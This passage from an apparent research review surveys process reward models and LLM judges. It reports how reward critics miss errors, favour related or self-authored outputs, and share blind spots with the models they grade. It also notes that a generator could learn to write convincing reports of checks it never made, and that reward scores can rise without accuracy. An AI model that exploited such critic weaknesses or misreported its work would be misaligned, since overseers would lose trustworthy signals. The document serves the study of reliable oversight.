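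The top row is o1-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024, and judges built on current frontier models would probably score higher. Process reward models seem to be improving more slowly. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares several of them, and the Qwen critic from January 2025 still has the best overall score, though the comparison doesn't cover the whole field.

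Other tests use deliberately planted errors. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes PRMBench, for which a language model altered solutions to introduce errors and people checked the results. This lets researchers choose which types of error to test, but planted errors may not resemble those a model makes by itself. The survey also lists MR-Ben, which extends step-checking to physics, chemistry, medicine, biology and code.

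### Why labels from sampled continuations make weaker critics

Math-Shepherd's critic learned from labels based on sampled continuations, which count a step as good if a model can reach the right answer from it. Zhang and colleagues compared this kind of label with two others by training three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Two copies learned from the same 860,000 solutions, one with labels based on eight continuations per step and the other with labels from a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The third learned from the human labels in PRM800K, which had about 264,000 examples left after the researchers removed overlaps with the test problems.

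| Source of step labels | F1 on GSM8K | F1 on Omni-MATH | Average F1 on ProcessBench | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Larger model's verdicts | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Continuation labels worked best on easy problems. But on Omni-MATH, the critic trained on continuation labels accepted 54% of the correct solutions, while the critic trained on the larger model's verdicts accepted 95%. This fits the tendency of continuation labels to mark valid steps as bad on hard problems. The critic trained on continuation labels also located only 12% of errors, compared with 22% for the other critic, probably in part because the models completing the solutions sometimes recover from a wrong step.

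Calling a step good only if several of its eight continuations succeed did not help. Zhang and colleagues tried every threshold up to seven out of eight, and performance fell as the threshold rose. A stricter rule presumably catches more wrong steps but mislabels an even larger number of valid ones.

Labels from continuations and labels from verdicts can be compared directly because they were applied to the same solutions. The advantage of human labels is harder to interpret because PRM800K contains different solutions. Still, PRM800K produced the best critic on both olympiad sets, even though it covers only MATH problems and has less than a third as many examples.

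To train the critics they released, Zhang and colleagues kept only solutions on which the continuations and the larger model agreed about where the error was. In a trial, this filter kept about 40% of the data, and a critic trained on that data did as well as one trained on the larger model's verdicts alone. But a wrong step would still enter the training data as valid if the larger Qwen model overlooked the error and a Qwen completer usually repaired it.

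### How best-of-N selection flatters a critic

The last column of the table, which reports best-of-8 selection, reverses the ranking. In this test, a generator writes eight solutions to a problem, the critic picks one, and only the final answer of that solution is graded. The continuation-trained critic did best of the three and the human-trained critic did worst. The differences are small, and all three did worse than taking the most common of the eight answers, which scored 66.2%.

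A reversal is possible because best-of-N selection doesn't check the reasoning. Suppose all eight solutions are unsound, but one reaches the right answer because two errors cancel out. A critic that overlooks the errors may pick that solution and get full credit. A stricter critic gives all eight low scores, picks more or less at random, and probably gets no credit.

Solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step are common on hard problems. Among ProcessBench solutions with right answers, annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of those for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. The solutions came from Qwen and Llama models from 2024, and no single model accounts for these rates.

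Zhang and colleagues then tested how well critics located the errors in these right-answer solutions. On the 259 cases from Omni-MATH, nine critics, most of them released by other teams, succeeded between 1% and 28% of the time. The two critics trained on the agreed labels succeeded 56% and 65% of the time. Four of the critics from other teams each gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. Since the final step usually states the answer, these critics may have been mostly checking the answer, even though their developers trained them to score steps.

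### Consistency without the question

A critic might also approve a solution because it is internally consistent, whether or not it solves the problem. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this by deleting the question, pairing the solution with a different question, changing the numbers in the question, or cutting out parts of the solution. They then measured how much the critics' scores changed and whether the critics could still pick good solutions.

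The next table gives the selection results for two critics. Each figure is the percentage of correct final answers, averaged over four test sets. Skywork's critic chose among 16 solutions by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The Llama critic, which scores whole solutions, chose among eight solutions by a much weaker Llama model.

| What the critic read | Skywork 1.5B critic | Llama 8B critic |
|---|---|---|
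| Nothing (no selection) | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 |
| Full solution, no question | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| Question and second half of solution | 65.5 | 32.2 |
| Question and first half of solution | 64.6 | 32.6 |
| Full solution with the wrong question | 65.4 | 24.0 |

When Xu and colleagues removed the question, Skywork's critic lost only 0.4 points of a 2.1-point benefit. They conclude that critics judge whether the reasoning is coherent more than whether it answers the question. But the question clearly mattered for the Llama critic, which lost 3 points of a 10.4-point benefit without it, as much as it lost when they removed the first half of the solution.

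The other changes also complicate the conclusion. With the wrong question, the Llama critic did slightly worse than no selection, so it must have been comparing the question with the solution. Changing the numbers in the question also moved scores more than deleting the question did. A simpler explanation for the small effect of deletion is that solutions usually restate the numbers and conditions they use, so a critic can often infer the question. The results still suggest that these critics may give high scores to solutions that start from a misread condition but are otherwise consistent. Xu and colleagues did not test this directly, and they judged selection by final answers, which can be correct even when the reasoning is faulty.

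### Right answers reached by shortcuts

Some solutions contain no obviously wrong step but skip the reasoning that the problem called for. In one example from *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), a model had to find the greatest length of a tour through 1,038 evenly spaced points on a circle. It stated a formula as known, checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and substituted 1,038. The researchers, at Alibaba, searched for such shortcuts in 3,528 solutions that eleven models wrote for competition and research-level problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry.

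GPT-4.1, an older model included as a weak reference, reached 44.1% of its right answers by a shortcut. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest share, at 8.2%. The other nine models fell between 11% and 29%. Shortcuts were also more common on harder problems. They appeared in 2.2% of all solutions, right or wrong, on easy textbook problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions.

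The shortcuts in Ren and colleagues' figures include some valid solutions by unintended methods. In another of their examples, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimated their size from the product's sixth root and multiplied nearby primes until the result matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the intended number theory, but the match proves the answer because a number has only one prime factorisation.

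The auditor was a panel of three language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. The majority verdict counted, but no model judged its own solutions. For those, the other two models had to agree. To check the panel, experts with doctorates in the relevant subjects labelled 300 solutions, one expert per solution, without seeing the panel's verdicts. The panel agreed with the experts 75.4% of the time. It missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts found and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions they considered clean.

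Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the panel missed more shortcuts than it wrongly flagged. But with the same error rates, the panel would overcount shortcuts if fewer than about 30% of solutions contained one, because there would be more clean solutions to flag by mistake. These error rates may not carry over exactly, because the expert sample included extra solutions that an earlier, single-model auditor had flagged. When Ren and colleagues used the expert labels to correct that auditor's rates, the estimates rose in all three subjects. It is therefore plausible that the panel undercounts shortcuts, but this is not guaranteed for every model.

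One model-written solution included a claim that an exhaustive check had shown a number to be prime, but the number equals 23² × 1,867. The earlier auditor accepted the claim, while the expert found the error by doing the arithmetic. Ren and colleagues found that the auditor tended to grade whether the text looked like a derivation, while experts checked whether the model had done the essential work. A generator could exploit this weakness by learning to write convincing reports of checks it never made.

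### Proofs and pessimistic verification

*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested critics on two sets of proofs with human labels. IMO-GradingBench has 1,000 graded solutions to problems at International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) level, and only those with full marks count as correct. Hard2Verify has 200 recent competition problems with solutions by strong models such as GPT-5. Critics had to accept or reject each proof as a whole, without locating errors.

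On IMO-GradingBench, GPT-5-mini accepted 91.7% of the correct proofs in a single reading. Its F1 score of 0.768 implies that it also accepted about 34% of the incorrect ones. Across the models Huang and colleagues tested, strong and weak critics accepted about the same share of correct proofs and differed mainly in how many incorrect ones they caught.

Pessimistic verification tries to catch more errors by reading a proof several times and rejecting it if any reading objects, which is the rule behind the earlier formula for repeated readings. Taking a majority vote among the readings made almost no difference in the paper's tests, as expected if most readings miss the hard errors.

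The version that worked best also changes how closely the critic looks. It reads the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. With three such rounds there are at most seven checks. On the full IMO-GradingBench set, this changed GPT-5-mini's results as follows:

| | One reading | Up to seven checks |
|---|---|---|
| Right proofs accepted | 91.7% | 85.0% |
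| Wrong proofs accepted | about 34% | 18.4% |
| F1 score | 0.768 | 0.833 |

At these rates, if half of a generator's proofs are right, 82% of the accepted proofs would be right instead of 73%. If only a tenth are right, the share would rise from 23% to 34%, so most accepted proofs would still be wrong.

The remaining false positives roughly indicate how much the misses overlap. When a proof is long enough to divide twice, the critic checks every line three times. If each check independently had a 34% chance of missing an error, only about 4% of wrong proofs would pass. The actual figure was 18.4%, which suggests that many misses recur from one check to the next. Some of these proofs may have lost a single mark for a gap that the critic considered acceptable, so repeated misses need not account for all of the difference.

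Human labels can also be wrong. Huang and colleagues reviewed cases in which pessimistic verification rejected a proof that the graders had marked as right. For GPT-5, 9 of 20 rejections identified a critical error that the graders had missed, 9 identified a minor flaw, and 2 were unfounded. For the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were unfounded. Pessimistic verification therefore suits a strong critic better than a weak one, which will report errors that don't exist if given enough chances. But Huang and colleagues were testing their own method and reviewed only its rejections, so their corrections could only raise its scores.

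They also used the method to help Gemini 3 Pro Preview solve the six problems of the 2025 IMO. The same model wrote, checked and revised the proofs. They graded its proofs at 13 of 42 points without checking, 17 with twelve repeated readings, and 22 with the progressive version. The progressive version used fewer tokens than the repeated readings but almost eight times as many as no checking. Six problems are too few to compare the methods reliably, but a model's objections to its own work seem able to improve it.

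### What fixed solutions leave out

In the benchmark tests, the critic's verdicts did not affect how the generator wrote, so each type of error appears in the wrong solutions about as often as the generators made it before any training against that critic. If one type occurs in 1% of a benchmark's wrong solutions, a critic that always misses it loses at most one percentage point of accuracy on those solutions. But if a generator were trained on that critic's scores, the same error could come to dominate its output on some problems. Liu and colleagues likewise warn that accuracy on labelled solutions may not match a critic's usefulness in selection or reinforcement learning.

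Few of these studies report whether the critic was related to the model that wrote the solution. Zheng and colleagues record which Qwen or Llama model wrote each ProcessBench solution, so one could compare critics on solutions from their own model family and from the other, but the main scores pool all the solutions. In the selection tests by Xu and colleagues, critics built on Qwen chose among a Qwen model's solutions and critics built on Llama chose among a Llama model's, so there is no unrelated pair for comparison.

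Ren and colleagues examined whether a judge is lenient towards its own solutions. GPT-5.2 flagged shortcuts in 35.3% of its own solutions and 41.9% of other models' solutions. The difference could be due to leniency, but GPT-5.2 may also have taken fewer shortcuts than the other models. The two outside judges flagged 21.6% of GPT-5.2's solutions, so even if GPT-5.2 was lenient with itself, it was still stricter than they were.

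## Whether related models make and miss the same mistakes

The danger of using a related critic depends on how often two models make the same mistakes on the same problems, and on whether sharing a developer or weights makes this more common. Some researchers count the errors that models share when answering the same questions. Others have models judge each other's solutions, which is closer to what a critic does in training.

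### Measuring overlap in errors

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so a measure of shared error has to subtract that agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, do this with a measure they call Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

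The observed agreement, *c*ₒᵦₛ, is the probability that the two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, averaged over all questions. If a model splits its probability between several options, the calculation uses the whole split and not only its top choice. The chance agreement, *c*ₑₓₚ, is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models give the right option average probabilities of *p*₁ and *p*₂, and each question has *m* options, then

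$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + \frac{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}{m-1}$$

The first term covers questions that both models get right, and the second covers questions on which both happen to pick the same wrong option. CAPA is 0 for models that agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 for models that always agree.

Two hypothetical models each answer 100 four-option questions, always with full confidence, and each gets 60 right. Their chance agreement is 0.36 + 0.16/3, or about 0.41. The table shows three ways their answers might overlap.

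| | Both right | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Observed agreement | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 36 | 16 | 5.3 | 41% | 0 |
| Errors on the same questions | 50 | 30 | 10 | 60% | 0.32 |
| The same errors on the same questions | 50 | 30 | 24 | 74% | 0.56 |

An older measure, error consistency, records only whether each model was right or wrong, so it gives the last two rows the same value, 0.58. But a critic that gets a different wrong answer from the generator's can still reject the generator's solution because the answers disagree, and it loses that basis for rejection when both get the same wrong answer.

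Unrelated models can also have a positive CAPA, because they tend to fail on the harder questions, as in the second row. Comparing the CAPA of different pairs is therefore safer than drawing strong conclusions from how far one pair's CAPA is from zero.

### Judges score similar models higher

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges favour models that make similar mistakes to their own. They chose 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions that still make sense without the answer options. MMLU-Pro is a hard multiple-choice exam covering 14 subjects. Each of 39 models answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in free text. The researchers used the chosen options to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

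Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Qwen2.5-7B got only 41% right on the multiple-choice version and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%.

Accuracy explains part of this correlation. The judges were fairly capable, so a more accurate model would tend to resemble them and also deserve a higher score. With accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 (for Llama-3.3-70B) and 0.65 (for three judges with 8 to 27 billion parameters). Similarity therefore accounts for roughly 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy leaves unexplained.

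The control for accuracy is imperfect because accuracy was measured on multiple-choice answers, while the judges graded free text. The scores also count all accepted answers, right or wrong, so they do not give a false positive rate. The result is a correlation, and showing that similarity causes the higher scores would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse, which Goel and colleagues call an open problem.

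They found a related pattern in 180 runs that trained a stronger model on a weaker model's answers. The stronger model improved more on tasks where the two had started with less similar errors. The correlation between error similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after they controlled for the difference in accuracy. These runs used ordinary training on labels, without a critic or a reward, but they also suggest that a model learns less from a supervisor that shares its mistakes.

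### How often two wrong models agree

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure, which was how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Their data came from two public leaderboards, HuggingFace's (349 models) and Stanford's Helm (71 models).

| | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42.3% | 60% |
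| Same wrong answer if models guessed at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Added by sharing a developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added by sharing a base architecture | 7.6 points | not recorded |
| Added if both models are well above average in accuracy | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

The last row adds up the regression effects for two models that are each one standard deviation above the mean. On HuggingFace, a shared developer and architecture together add 14 points, far more than high accuracy does. On Helm, accuracy matters much more than a shared developer. In a third data set, where 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, the effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from zero.

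Models can choose the same wrong answer more often than random guessing would predict because people who write exam questions include tempting wrong options. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will also count as making the same mistake, and this will happen most often with accurate models. Neither problem easily explains why models from the same developer agree more than other models of similar accuracy.

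It can also be hard to tell whether two models are related. When two of Meta's Llama models on Helm both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time, which is unsurprising because one is a version of the other that also reads images. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

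These figures can be converted into a false positive rate for a critic that solves the problem itself and compares answers. Such a critic accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, which can happen without any favouritism towards the generator. If it fails on half of the problems that the generator fails on, and its wrong answers match the generator's 60% of the time, it will accept 30% of the generator's wrong answers. It will accept nearly half if the match rate is 97%, and about 17% if its wrong answers are random picks from three wrong options.

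Kim and colleagues simulated such critics by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied the key, especially those from the same developer. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it counted their correct answers as wrong wherever the key was wrong.

Choosing a critic from another developer may also help less as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar errors. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Kim and colleagues likewise found that accurate models share more errors even when their developers and architectures differ. Both studies predate the current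 frontier models, so it is uncertain how far the trend has continued.

### Two kinds of judge, the same errors

Even critics that work in different ways can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary judges, which reason in words (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash), with two "decision models", which only assign a probability to each permitted answer (TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider). All five rated essays, dialogues, chemistry answers and other texts that people had already scored with the same rubrics.

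For each of seven data sets with graded scales, the researchers took the 12 errors a decision model made most confidently and counted how often the three judges gave the same wrong rating.

| | Jev's confident errors | Decider's confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' verdicts that repeat the error | 96.0% | 86.5% |
| Expected if the errors were independent | 50.3% | 47.9% |
| Repeated by more expensive models from the same three companies | 94.8% | 79.8% |

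The expected rate is high because it allows for strictness that the judges share, reflecting how often each judge gave the same wrong rating to other texts with the same human rating on the same criterion. The excess above this rate therefore comes from particular texts that several models misjudge in the same way.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements. In the data sets with several human raters, the raters disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. Shared training data could also explain some of the overlap, since part of the Decider's training data has labels from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same family as one of the judges. TypeSafe has not disclosed Jev's training data.

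Rao and Callison-Burch combined the judges and a decision model into a jury and took the median rating, but the jury was never clearly more accurate than its best member. This result, like the earlier estimate for nine leading judges, is a reason not to treat agreement between critics as confirmation. On all seven data sets, the models agreed with each other more than with the human raters.

Some other evidence suggests more independence between models. In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026), a GPT-4o judge and a Claude judge scored database queries that another OpenAI model had written, and their scores correlated at only 0.43. This correlation covers all the queries, so it does not show whether the judges differ on the wrong queries that one of them confidently accepts.

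### Critics on their own, their family's and other families' solutions

Lu and colleagues made the broadest comparison of related and unrelated critics. They tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine tasks: two sets of mathematics problems, three exams in science and social science, a test of common sense, and three kinds of generated puzzle. In the main comparison, 21 models that had finished post-training (the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant) acted as critics. Each judged its own solutions, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families.

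| Who wrote the solutions | False positive rate of critics that are better solvers | Verifier gain | Effect of reasoning post-training on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critic itself | Higher | Smallest | Lower |
| Another model in its family | Higher | Slightly larger | Lower for Qwen3 |
| A model from another family | Slightly lower | Largest | Higher |

Better solvers were more accurate critics overall because they rejected fewer correct solutions, but they also accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and from models in the same family. Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models, the strongest families in the study, gained very little from checking their own work.

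The last column comes from comparing base Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with their post-trained versions. Post-training included GRPO for both families and raised accuracy at solving the problems by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. Afterwards, both families accepted a larger share of their own wrong solutions but became more useful critics of other families' solutions.

Lu and colleagues count some closely related models as different families. They separate DeepSeek models from Qwen models, although the DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on solutions from its own R1 model. They also separate the raw and post-trained versions of a model. Some critics in the "other family" group were therefore grading closely related models, which probably makes the measured difference between families smaller than it would be for unrelated models.

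The researchers also measured how similar two models' solutions were, so that they didn't have to rely on the labels. They used a separate program to turn each solution into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists. Among 12 of the smaller models, critics accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled their own, both within and between families. When the critic and generator came from different families, the gain fell as their solutions became more similar. Within families, the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

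A second measure, the probability that the critic assigned to the generator's text, gave the same result for false positives. Lu and colleagues first subtracted each generator's average, because some models write more predictable text than others. The adjusted measure was how much more probable a generator's text was under one critic than under other critics.

#### Where checking helps most

Critics helped most on Sudoku, on logic puzzles that ask for true or false values satisfying a formula, and on the two sets of mathematics problems. A filled-in Sudoku grid is easy to check because one only has to look for repeated numbers. Gains were smaller on the exams and the common-sense questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as finding it. They were also smaller on matrix multiplication, even though it is purely mechanical, because the models had no shortcut for checking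 a product and more or less had to compute it again.

A critic can catch an error in a Sudoku solution without knowing how to solve the puzzle, but a critic that shares the generator's false belief about chemistry will accept an answer based on it. Yet self-checking produced little gain on any of the tasks, even those where answers were easy to check.

### Why strong models gain little from checking themselves

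To test whether strong models already check their work while solving, Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one such phrase appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the families that did gain something from checking themselves.

Suppose a model makes errors in 40 of 100 first drafts and can detect half of those errors when it rereads. If it does not reread while solving, it submits 40 wrong solutions, and as a critic it accepts 20 of them, a false positive rate of 50%. If training then teaches it to reread and correct its work while solving, it submits only 20 wrong solutions, all with errors it can't detect. Its false positive rate on its own work rises to 100% and its gain falls to zero, even though its ability to detect errors has not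 changed.

A model's false positive rate on its own work may therefore rise because the model has become better at solving problems, not because it has become more biased. This hardly helps someone who wants to use the model as its own critic, because the remaining errors are the ones it both makes and fails to notice. Another model's success in catching those errors is thus more informative than a comparison of average gains.

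The gains are also hard to compare because they depend on the generator's accuracy. When a strong model checks its own work, the generator is strong too, while the other families it checks include many weak generators. The earlier critic that accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones adds 25 points when the generator is right half the time, but only about 6 when it is right 90% of the time. Even an impartial critic would therefore gain less from checking its own work than from checking other models' work if it were the best solver in the group.

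The keyword count is weak evidence by itself. A model can write "wait" without checking anything, and comparing four model families is not enough to separate the effect of self-checking from other differences between them. The explanation also covers only part of the pattern, since it does not obviously predict that critics will accept more wrong answers from the models they resemble.

Lu and colleagues also asked each critic for one verdict on a whole response and compared it with the known answer. A solution that reached the right answer through a bad step counted as right, so a critic that rejected it counted as mistaken. The study therefore measured shared errors in answers. It did not test whether related models also overlook the same faulty steps in solutions with correct answers, which is important for critics that score reasoning.

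### The same wrong answers in front of every critic

A fairer test gives all critics the same wrong answers. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with six open models that read text and images, using questions about medical scans and other clinical images from five data sets. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, including its own, in a fresh conversation and without being told which model had written them. A statistical model then separated each critic's general leniency, how convincing each generator's errors were to critics in general, and whether a critic was especially likely to accept its own errors.

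All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than comparable errors from other models, with odds of acceptance between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high. At those ratios, a critic that accepts half of another model's wrong answers would accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

The critics did not know who had written the answers, so the researchers looked for the cause by hiding the proposed answer and asking each model to solve the problem again. On questions a model had got wrong, its new answer was the same as the old one, or compatible with it, 79.0% of the time. This suggests that most of the effect comes from repeating the mistake, which does not require the model to recognise its own writing. It also suggests that a critic with the same weights would not be much safer if it solved the problem from scratch.

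Asking a narrower question helped somewhat. When a second attempt disagreed with the accepted answer, Jin and colleagues had the model identify the smallest visible difference between the two, then look for that difference without seeing either answer. This revoked 12.1% of the right acceptances and 23.9% of the wrong ones, so the model had evidently missed some errors that it was able to see.

The models were small, and medical images seem to be especially hard. The rate at which critics accepted wrong answers was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical questions than on general ones. A short answer about a scan gives a critic less to check than a worked solution, where each step is another chance to notice a mistake. The comparison also groups a model's relatives, such as Google's Gemma and MedGemma, with all other models, so it shows the effect of identical weights but not of a shared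 family.

### Self-preference

Other research tests whether judges favour their own responses when choosing between two, a tendency called self-preference. Early studies often compared the scores a judge gave its own responses with those it gave other models' responses, but a strong model may deserve its high scores. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) corrects for this by subtracting a "gold" judgment, which stands in for the response's true quality, from the judge's score.

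Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this is still not enough. A model usually fails on questions it finds hard, and it also judges answers to those questions poorly, so it may vote for its own wrong answer because it is guessing. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and counted only the resulting drop in votes as self-preference.

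They reproduced four earlier studies and applied this control, using 16 models and nine data sets. About half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. In a reading-comprehension test, for example, Qwen2.5-7B voted for its own wrong answer 30.0% of the time but would have voted for another model's wrong answer 6.5 percentage points more often.

The results differ for Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests. On this set, a panel of three other models decided which response was worse.

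| Size of the judge | Votes for its own worse response | Difference from votes for another model's worse response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7B | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| 14B | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32B | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest judge chose almost at random, so its apparent bias was only noise. The largest made far fewer mistakes, but it would have avoided more than half of those it made on its own responses if another model had written the worse response. This looks similar to what Lu and colleagues found with better solvers, although AlpacaEval measures preferences between open-ended responses, not the correctness of reasoning.

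Self-preference and shared blind spots are different problems, and a judge can have either one without the other. Suppose every model treats a certain false theorem as true. A judge that accepts proofs using the theorem, whichever model wrote them, shows no self-preference, but a generator trained on its scores will still be rewarded for using the theorem. The control that Roytburg and colleagues introduced removes errors of this kind along with the guessing, so the smaller bias they report does not mean that judges catch more errors.

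Newer models still show self-preference, but how much depends on how it is measured. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), recent GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. All of them placed their own answers higher than the outside judges did, and the two GPT models did so most. Claude Opus ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the outside judges also put Opus first, and it hardly inflated its own scores. One Qwen model inflated its scores but rarely ranked first because its answers were too weak.

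### Errors that a model corrects only in someone else's text

A model may recognise an error in someone else's text but fail to react to it in its own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same error in one of two positions. In one version, the user's message contained the question and a wrong answer or faulty solution. In the other, that answer or solution appeared as the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. Nothing else changed, so any difference in how the model responds must come from who appeared to have written the error.

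The errors ranged from trivial ones, such as answering 3 to 1 + 1, to faulty steps in GSM8K problems and real mistakes from PRM800K. If *A*ₒwₙ is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the right answer when the error is in its own reply, and *A*ᵤₛₑᵣ the share when it is in the user's message, the measure is

$$1 - \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}$$

Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot. Unlike the blind spots discussed so far, it depends on where the error is, not what type it is. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%, so the models corrected only about a third as many errors in their own text as in the user's. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

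Post-training seems to be the main cause. In five common collections of example conversations, the typical response contained no phrase such as "wait" or "however", so models trained on them had few examples of mid-response correction to learn from. Such phrases were frequent in collections written by reasoning models. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these collections, its blind spot on the GSM8K errors fell from 97% to 35%. Reasoning models already had little or no blind spot.

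Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B went from 11.7% correct answers to 86.8%, slightly above its score with reasoning on. The models could therefore correct these errors but mostly did not without the added word.

This is encouraging for critics that share weights with their generator. A critic normally reads the solution in a new prompt, as text from someone else, and models corrected errors more often under those conditions. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends reviewing work in a fresh session for this reason, although it did not measure the blind spot.

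However, Tsui inserted most of these errors, and the tested model would not have made many of them itself. When errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected were presented as the user's text, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. For the rest, it is unclear whether the model lacked the knowledge or failed to use it. A new prompt can remove the effect of authorship, but it does not give the model knowledge that it lacked when it wrote the solution.

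In Jin and colleagues' tests with medical images, models checked and revised their own answers over five rounds. By the end, the models had corrected 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the data set. Another 66.9% to 96.0% were still wrong, but the models had marked them as correct.

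## Training runs with process reward models

When a critic's scores become the reward, the generator adapts to them, so the scores may rise for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In the runs described here, critics' scores for reasoning supplied all or part of the reward, and accuracy was measured with known answers or program tests. Most of the runs paired a Qwen generator with a critic built on Qwen, so they show what can happen with related critics, but not whether unrelated ones would have done better.

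### Two critics before training

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, studied process reward models from Qwen and Skywork, first on fixed solutions and then in training. For the fixed tests, they built PRM-BiasBench by having GPT-4o edit ProcessBench solutions, or their questions, in eight ways. An automatic check and some manual review confirmed that each edit was of the intended kind.

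Four of the edits change only the wording or order of the text, so they should not affect the score. The other four should lower it. In one of these, Jeff's work is 8 miles away in the question, but the solution still uses the original 3 miles. In another, the solution contains an unfounded assumption, such as that two numbers are both greater than 20.

The table gives the average change in a solution's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the 7-billion-parameter version of each critic. The Qwen critic looks for the first error, so a solution's score is its lowest step score. The Skywork critic estimates the chance of success after each step, so a solution's score is its last step score.

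| Edit | Qwen critic | Skywork critic |
|---|---|---|
| *Score should not change* | | |
| Rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Made shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| *Score should fall* | | |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption inserted | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question swapped for another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
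| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The Qwen critic evidently checks a solution's numbers against the question when it is given one, but its scores hardly change when the question is removed. Xu and colleagues had found the same contrast. Swapping in a different question is a better test than removing the question, because the solution then answers the wrong question.

The paper gives two incompatible accounts of the swapped questions, so it is unclear which critic handles mismatched questions better. In discussing a plot of the results, Tiwari and colleagues describe a peak near −0.8 for the Skywork critic and almost no change for the Qwen critic. In the table, however, the Qwen critic reacts more strongly. The table also gives the Skywork critic's changes a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most about 15% of solutions can have lost 0.8 or more.

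### Scores that rose without accuracy

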